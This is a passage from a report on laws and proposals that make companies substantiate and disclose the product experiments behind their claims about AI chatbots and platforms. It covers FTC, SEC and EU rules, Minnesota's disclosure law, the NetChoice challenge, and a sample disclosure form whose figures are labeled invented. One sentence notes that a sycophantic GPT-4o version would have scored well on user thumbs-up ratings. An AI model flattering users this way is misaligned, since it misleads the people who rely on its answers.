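
### Europe, Britain and earnings calls

European law has a similar effect. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts or regulators can order a company to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the company fails. UK courts have a similar power. The Advertising Standards Authority, the UK industry's own regulator, also requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

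US securities law is the main check on what companies tell investors. Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits false statements about important facts, as well as accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. But the rule doesn't require a company to have a study before it makes a claim. Investors who sue have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. The law also protects many forecasts if the company gives suitable warnings. Amazon's expectation that its assistant would bring in over $10 billion a year is partly a forecast, while its 60% figure describes something that had already happened.

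*“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the SEC has brought cases over exaggerated AI claims since 2024, starting with investment advisers that misrepresented their use of AI. Fleischaker, a lawyer, advises companies to check their earnings call scripts as well as their advertisements. This is sensible because a figure from an earnings call often ends up in marketing, where companies must have evidence before they make a claim.

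### What the rules don't reach

The duty to hold evidence covers objective claims, so a company can escape it by being vague. An advertiser needs evidence to claim "no impact" but not to call its chatbot "delightful". OpenAI's later statement that its measures of trust "have remained strong" falls in between because it implies that measurements exist but gives no standard for "strong". Vagueness isn't always a defense, though. NAD took Microsoft's claim that Copilot worked "seamlessly" across a customer's data to mean that users would have fewer manual steps. It recommended that Microsoft disclose the tool's limits because people still had to copy text from Copilot's chat tool into Word.

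The FTC's health guidance counts press releases and interviews as advertising when a company uses them to promote a product. An executive's testimony to a jury or answers to a regulator may not count. Knowingly lying in either setting can be a crime, but the executive doesn't need a study before making a claim. This gap particularly affects null claims, which companies often make to regulators and juries.

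Even when a company has good evidence, the public may never see it. The FTC asks for substantiation privately and rarely announces an investigation before it ends. In 1984 it argued that the public could contribute little, since the question was what evidence the advertiser held. That argument is weak for large experiments, where outsiders can find mistakes the company missed, as an outsider did with Upworthy's headline tests. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing, and one also wanted the company to publish the results on its website. The FTC declined, saying its order already gave consumers enough protection.

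The law should therefore make readers only slightly more confident in a claim they can't check. In the earlier invented example, an announcement of "no impact" raised the probability that a company's ads were harmless from 50% to 61%. If fear of the FTC made a company with harmful ads 50% likely to make the announcement, rather than 60%, the probability would rise to 66%.

That fear may be small, because enforcement is slow. Workado advertised its accuracy figures for about 19 months, and the final order came 14 months after the ads ended. POM's disputed ads began in 2003, but the FTC filed its complaint only in 2010, and the appeals court ruled in 2015.

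### Industry's objections to stricter standards

Companies object that strict standards suppress true claims. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an early law review note, calls the rule "a headache for advertisers" in the rest of its title. Part of the problem is that an advertiser can break the law by saying something true. A small company may know from experience that its product works but be unable to afford a formal study.

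POM similarly argued that randomized trials of food were impractical, expensive and sometimes unethical. Srinivasan wrote that POM had already sponsored several such trials, and that a company without one could still describe weaker evidence if it clearly disclosed the limitations. But the court sided with POM in rejecting the FTC's demand for two trials for every future disease claim. The judges found that this requirement could keep useful information from consumers even when one excellent trial had settled the question. WLF's *The D.C. Circuit’s “POM Wonderful” Decision* (2015), a commentary from a group that defends business interests, treated the ruling as a setback for the FTC's wider effort to require randomized trials for health claims.

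Requiring a company to have evidence for its own advertising burdens innovation much less than regulating a tool because of what customers might do with it, since the company can still sell the product without the claim. AI companies and some officials say that regulation could hold back a young industry. Their concern figured in the case of Rytr, an AI writing tool that drew an FTC order in 2024 because customers could use it to produce fake reviews. The FTC canceled the order in December 2025, and Mufarrige described this as part of an effort to stop "burdening lawful innovation".

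The cost objection is also weaker for A/B tests than for clinical trials. A large platform can often repeat a test within weeks, and the second result would correct for the luck that inflates a winning first result. Smaller companies have cheap options too. If Workado had run its detector on 1,000 marketing texts of known origin, it could have measured the detector's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Or it could have kept the 98.3% figure and said the figure applied only to academic writing.

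## Rules that would make companies disclose their experiments

US advertising law requires a company to hold evidence for its claims but lets it keep that evidence private. The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a state law in effect since July 1, 2025, requires platforms to describe on their websites every product experiment that involved at least 1,000 users, even if they have never made a public claim about it. The description must cover every version the platform compared.

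Platforms have to report how each version affected how much people viewed or engaged with three kinds of content: content that users rate as high or low quality, content that does or doesn't match their expressed preferences, and content that breaks the platform's own policies. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions*, a platform can't infer an expressed preference from comments, reshares or time spent on a post, which are the easiest proxy metrics to collect.

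Ravi Iyer, a former research manager at Meta who helped design the law, explained the reasoning behind it in a July 2024 op-ed. He had helped produce dozens of internal reports on Facebook's news feed, and found that tuning it for engagement often exposed people to more harassment, misinformation and graphic content. If a law had required Facebook to publish only engagement figures, those changes would have looked like successes.

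The law also doesn't clearly require companies to report every outcome of an experiment. If Meta ran the test behind its 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions on enough Minnesotans, it would have to describe the test and report any effect on, for example, low-quality content, but it might not have to report the effect on sessions. Platforms must separately publish how much time account holders spend on the platform, from the 10th percentile to the 99.9th. Those figures would show how much time the heaviest users spend, but not whether any particular change caused it.

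The law doesn't define "product experiment", set how often platforms must update their lists, or require them to report group sizes or confidence intervals. A platform that never asks users which posts they consider low quality will also have no results on that question to publish.

### Whether the law reaches chatbots

The law applies to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in Minnesota, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Scope; Exclusions* (2024). A platform must let people create, share and view user-generated content, and a substantial purpose of it must be social interaction, content sharing or personal networking. The definition excludes search providers, as well as online shops where user reviews and comments are incidental. Google's tests of AI Overviews and Amazon's tests of its shopping assistant therefore almost certainly fall outside the law.

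ChatGPT probably wouldn't count as a platform, since people mainly use it to get answers rather than to share things with each other. An app built around a feed of AI-made videos that people post for one another probably would. Instagram clearly does, so if Meta tested a chatbot inside Instagram on enough people, it would have to describe the test. But it would only have to report results about the content people viewed, not whether they trusted the chatbot or took its advice.

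This law defines a "user" as an account holder located in Minnesota, where about 1.7% of Americans live. If a platform's users are spread across the country like the population, a nationwide test of about 59,000 people would include 1,000 Minnesotans. A platform could avoid disclosure by leaving Minnesota out of its tests, which would raise the standard error of a national test by less than 1%. A federal law with the same wording would be much harder to avoid.

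The Minnesota Legislature's *Enforcement Authority* (2024) lets only the attorney general sue over a violation. But anyone can do a first check for compliance, because platforms must make the list of experiments easy to find on their websites. Large platforms run thousands of tests a year, so a list of only a handful would suggest that the platform was ignoring the law or keeping its tests out of Minnesota. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, a 2026 amendment, keeps the experiment clause and, from July 2027, also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages.

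### NetChoice's lawsuit

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued Minnesota in federal court the day before the law took effect. According to Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025), the case went to Judge Nancy Brasel. Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend a law, so platforms have to comply unless a court orders otherwise.

NetChoice's (2025) main argument is that ranking posts is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of stories, and that free speech protections keep the state from forcing companies to publish information about it. The group also sees the disclosures as a way to pressure platforms into changing what they show. Paul Taske, who helps run NetChoice's litigation, told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025) that the government can't do this indirectly any more than it can directly.

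Supporters of the law hope publicity will change how platforms behave, but publicity has that effect on any business, and US courts often let states require companies to disclose plain facts about their own products. Courts are more skeptical when a state makes a company take a position on something controversial. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the platform X against a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An experiment's result is closer to a plain fact. If a platform reports that version B showed people 4% more posts they had rated as low quality, it is reporting a measurement, and its users made the judgment about quality.

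NetChoice also argues that the law takes companies' trade secrets without compensation, and its press release identifies algorithms as the secrets at stake. This objection is stronger against the clause that makes platforms explain how they weight signals when ranking posts than against the experiment clause. A company can usually publish the result of a test without publishing any code. Still, a complete list of experiments would show competitors which features a company was considering, and the law doesn't let platforms delay publication until a feature is released.

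NetChoice also objects that the law demands data from around the world. That seems right for the figures on time spent, which cover "all platform account holders", but the experiment clause counts only users in Minnesota. The group's complaint about vague terms also has some merit, since a platform can't be sure whether gradually releasing a new feature counts as an experiment. Jane Kirtley, a media law professor at the University of Minnesota, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that such challenges have succeeded before. The legislature could fix the vagueness by adding a definition.

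Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded publicly that companies had "tested powerful and addictive new algorithms and features on Minnesotans effectively in secret". That explains why the state wanted the law but doesn't answer the constitutional objection. MLex's *Minnesota moves to dismiss amended US court challenge to social media warnings* (2026) reports that, in a separate case over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media, the state has argued that the law regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection. The same argument might work better for experiments, because companies would be disclosing their own findings rather than the state's message.

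### Researcher access in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request platforms' data, instead of making platforms publish it. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers have been able to apply for unpublished data since October 29, 2025. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Recital 12, part of its preamble, lists A/B test results as an example of data that researchers can request. Recitals don't create duties by themselves, but this one would make it hard for a platform to argue that researchers can't request data from its experiments.

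A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether to send the platform a formal request. The decision is due within 80 working days, although the regulator can take longer if it gives reasons. Even for an application filed on the first day, then, a decision would not have been due until late February 2026.

The platform can then ask for changes to the request, for example because the data don't exist. It can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds, but it can seek stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work in a secure system that they can't take data out of. This seems a better answer to the trade-secret problem than full publication or full secrecy.

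The EU approach could give researchers far more detail than Minnesota's list, but researchers have to know what to ask for, and the data catalogues that platforms should publish needn't be complete. Researchers also can't make a platform run a new experiment, so a company that avoids testing for harm has no results from such tests to share.

The project must also help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to consumer protection, minors, elections and freedom of information. A researcher might request Google's own tests of AI Overviews by arguing that lost traffic endangers news sites and therefore freedom of information. A request for a test done only on Americans, such as OpenAI's first trial of ads, would be harder to justify.

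Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has formally designated as very large, meaning they average more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In July 2025, Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* listed 19 companies with designated services, including Amazon, Google and Meta but not OpenAI. OpenAI later reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, but researchers gain no rights under Article 40 until the Commission designates the service.

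Platforms have resisted even a weaker part of Article 40, which covers data anyone can already see on their sites. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to such data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same failure. Companies have more to lose from sharing unpublished experiments, so they will probably resist that at least as strongly.

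### The FTC's orders on companion chatbots

The FTC can also demand information about companies' internal tests, including tests of chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

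Companies' answers to these orders are largely confidential, so readers have to wait for the FTC to summarize them. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. OpenAI and its competitors replace their models many times in a period that long. The orders are probably more useful to the FTC itself, which can learn which tests a company ran and which it avoided, then request the right documents in a later case.

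### What each proposal would fix

Many proposals for disclosure overlap, but each is aimed at a different fault in the evidence.

| Proposal | Fault it addresses | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of experiments, with entries made before the results | Hiding tests that went badly | Register a test of a poor metric |
| Publication of all results on a fixed metric | Reporting whichever metric improved | Tune the product to that metric |
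| Independent audit | Errors and omissions that outsiders can't see | Choose a lenient auditor |
| Long-term holdout groups | Missing effects that take months to appear | Let good changes hide a bad one |
| Legal protection for browser-extension studies | Depending on the company for all the evidence | Redesign its site so that the extension stops working |

A register would do the most to correct selective reporting, because readers could count the tests. To avoid revealing its plans early, a company could file a sealed description on the day a test begins. The register could publish the date and, a year later, open the description. Every entry would have to open automatically, since a company that chose which ones to open could still hide its failures. Someone would also have to enforce the deadlines. US law has for years required results from many clinical trials to appear on a public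 register, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only about 41% of the trials they examined had met the deadline.

A fixed metric is useful only if it is well chosen. If regulators had chosen users' thumbs-up ratings for chatbots in 2024, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have scored well. Companies should have to publish at least one outcome that they don't use to train the product.

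An auditor could confirm that the register was complete and that the company's code produced the published numbers. The code is worth checking. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share their data and code. They also cite a large project in which independent analysts reanalysed published studies and reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but got a closely matching number only 34% of the time. An auditor should therefore also try other reasonable ways of analysing the data.

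The most detailed holdout proposal is a Minnesota Legislature bill, *SF 4380* (March 2026). Platforms would have to keep at least one group of users away from changes to their recommendation systems for 12 months or more. Each year they would have to publish how that group and everyone else scored on measures of "long-term user value", and pay for an independent audit. The measures would have to be based on what users say they want, through surveys or settings, and not on clicks or viewing time.

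The bill covers a wider range of companies than the existing law because it applies to any online platform that uses personal data to choose what to show. That includes advertisements, so the bill could reach ads in ChatGPT, which OpenAI chooses partly from people's past chats. Companies would also have to publish the goals and metrics they use to judge the teams that design these systems. That information would have helped jurors assess what Meta's executives said about time spent on Instagram.

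One holdout group can't separate the effects of different changes, though. For example, a platform might make ten changes in a year, nine of which each raise the share of satisfied users by 0.5 percentage points and one of which lowers it by 3. The published comparison would show only a net gain of 1.5 points, so readers couldn't tell that one change did serious harm. The platform could find the harmful change by keeping a separate holdout group for each major change, but more users would then miss improvements.

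The bill would let the state exempt changes that prevent immediate harm, but only if they don't also increase engagement or revenue. A safety fix that also made the app more popular could therefore reach the holdout group a year late. Users could claim at least $5,000 each per violation, so a single violation affecting 1 million Minnesotans could cost a company $5 billion.

Browser-extension studies are the only proposal in the table that doesn't rely on the company's own experiments. The study of Google's AI summaries worked because an extension could change what consenting participants saw. But a company may claim that the extension breaks its terms of service. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using an extension to study political ads. A law could protect researchers if participants agree to take part and the extension doesn't collect other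 people's private data. Such a law would help less with phone apps, which usually don't allow extensions.

### Privacy, cost and the risk of less testing

Totals for large groups reveal little about any one person, but a series of small, overlapping totals can reveal private information. Suppose a company reports that 7 of 101 users in a group showed signs of distress, and later reports 6 of 100 after one person left. Anyone who knows who left can infer that this person showed signs of distress. Companies can largely avoid this by publishing results only for large groups and giving approved researchers access to the rest on a secure system.

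Another objection is that nobody would read the disclosures. If a platform lists 10,000 experiments a year and a person spends five minutes on each, reading the list would take more than 800 hours. The list would also contain many flukes. With three outcomes per experiment, about 1,500 of the 30,000 results would be statistically significant even if none of the changes did anything, and half of those would look harmful, so journalists and lawyers could always find something alarming.

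But even dull results are useful in bulk if companies publish them in a form that computers can read. With a full list, an outsider could estimate how much the true effects of similar features vary, instead of guessing, before shrinking a reported gain. Suppose the published effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and each has a standard error of 0.4. The standard deviation of the true effects is then about

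√(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 points.

A reader could use this to shrink a 1-point gain reported by the same company to 1 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36 points.

Publishing should take a large platform little extra work, because its testing software already records most of the information. A more serious risk is that companies will test less, or test only outcomes unlikely to embarrass them. If they release features to everyone without an experiment, both they and the public will know less about the effects. Companies are unlikely to stop experimenting, because they need experiments to improve their products. They could much more easily drop studies of harm, which bring in no revenue.

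One way to reduce this danger is to tie disclosure to public claims. A company could keep its ordinary tests private, but if it told the public that a feature had increased purchases or hadn't reduced trust, it would have to publish the test behind the claim and list every related test. This would discourage unsupported claims without penalizing research. The rule wouldn't reveal harms that a company never mentions, so for serious risks such as self-harm, regulators would still need the power to demand existing test results, and perhaps to make companies run new tests.

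### A disclosure form for one test

The 33 guidelines from Kelly and colleagues are a good starting point for deciding what such a company should publish. They concern randomized studies of how access to AI affects people, and several apply directly to company tests. Researchers should choose a single main outcome before the test begins, count everyone they assigned to a group, and give exact p-values with confidence intervals. They should also report harms even when these aren't statistically significant, say who paid for the work, and name the situations where the result doesn't apply.

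Other guidelines don't fit an ordinary A/B test. One calls for informed consent, which companies seldom seek for a particular test, and another recommends interviewing participants about how they used the AI. Following all 33 would also be expensive, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has yet tested whether doing so improves research.

The form below is a shorter version for companies. It adds a list of related tests, which the guidelines don't require but readers need in order to correct for selective reporting. The company, the test and all the numbers are invented.

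| Item | Company's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Ads do not meaningfully reduce trust in our chatbot" |
| People eligible | US adults on the free plan who had used the chatbot in the past 30 days |
| Product tested | The same model version throughout, with one labeled ad below about 1 in 10 answers |
| Groups | 60,112 people with ads and 59,888 without, assigned at random |
| Timing | Plan registered February 15; test ran for 12 weeks from March 1; one analysis, at the end |
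| Main outcome | Share who agreed in week 12 that "I can rely on this chatbot's answers" |
| Evidence that this measures trust | In an earlier study, people who agreed were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice |
| Largest acceptable loss | 1 percentage point, set in the registered plan |
| Result | 69.4% with ads, 70.0% without: a change of −0.6 points (95% interval −1.3 to +0.1, p = 0.09) |
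| Exposure | 71% of the group with ads saw at least one; the result includes the others |
| People lost | 8.0% with ads and 7.0% without stopped using the chatbot; about 34,000 and 35,000 answered the survey |
| Subgroups named in advance | Heaviest users: −1.9 points (−3.6 to −0.2). People over 65: −0.3 points (−2.5 to +1.9) |
| Other outcomes | Messages per week: −0.4% (−1.3% to +0.5%). Thumbs-up rate: no change (−0.2 to +0.2 points) |
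| Related tests | Two: a two-week pilot with 4,000 people (+0.9 points, −1.9 to +3.7), and a test canceled after a software fault |
| What users knew | They could see the ads but didn't know about the test |
| Who ran it | The company's own analysts, with no outside check |
| Not tested | People under 18, subscribers, other countries, more frequent ads |
| Does the result support the claim? | No, because the interval includes losses of more than 1 point |

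Without the form, this company could truthfully have announced that ads had "no statistically significant impact" on trust. It could also have cited the pilot and said that trust rose by 0.9 points. The completed form shows that the larger test did not rule out a loss bigger than the company's own limit.

It also shows that about 600 more people left the group with ads than would have at the other group's rate. Kelly and colleagues recommend treating a difference like this as a possible sign of harm. The survey missed those people. If ads drove them away and they had all lost trust in the chatbot, the true fall would be about 1.3 points rather than 0.6, assuming the people who answered the survey were typical of those who stayed.

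The result for the heaviest users is uncertain because its p-value, about 0.03, misses the 0.025 threshold that the Bonferroni correction sets for two subgroups. Kelly and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, p < 0.005, for new claims about AI's effects, though they allow exceptions for very large registered studies. If 10% of a company's ideas work and its tests have 80% power, the stricter standard would cut the share of wins that are false from 22% to under 3%, but each test would need about 70% more people. The company should run a larger test on heavy users before concluding that ads do or don't reduce their trust.
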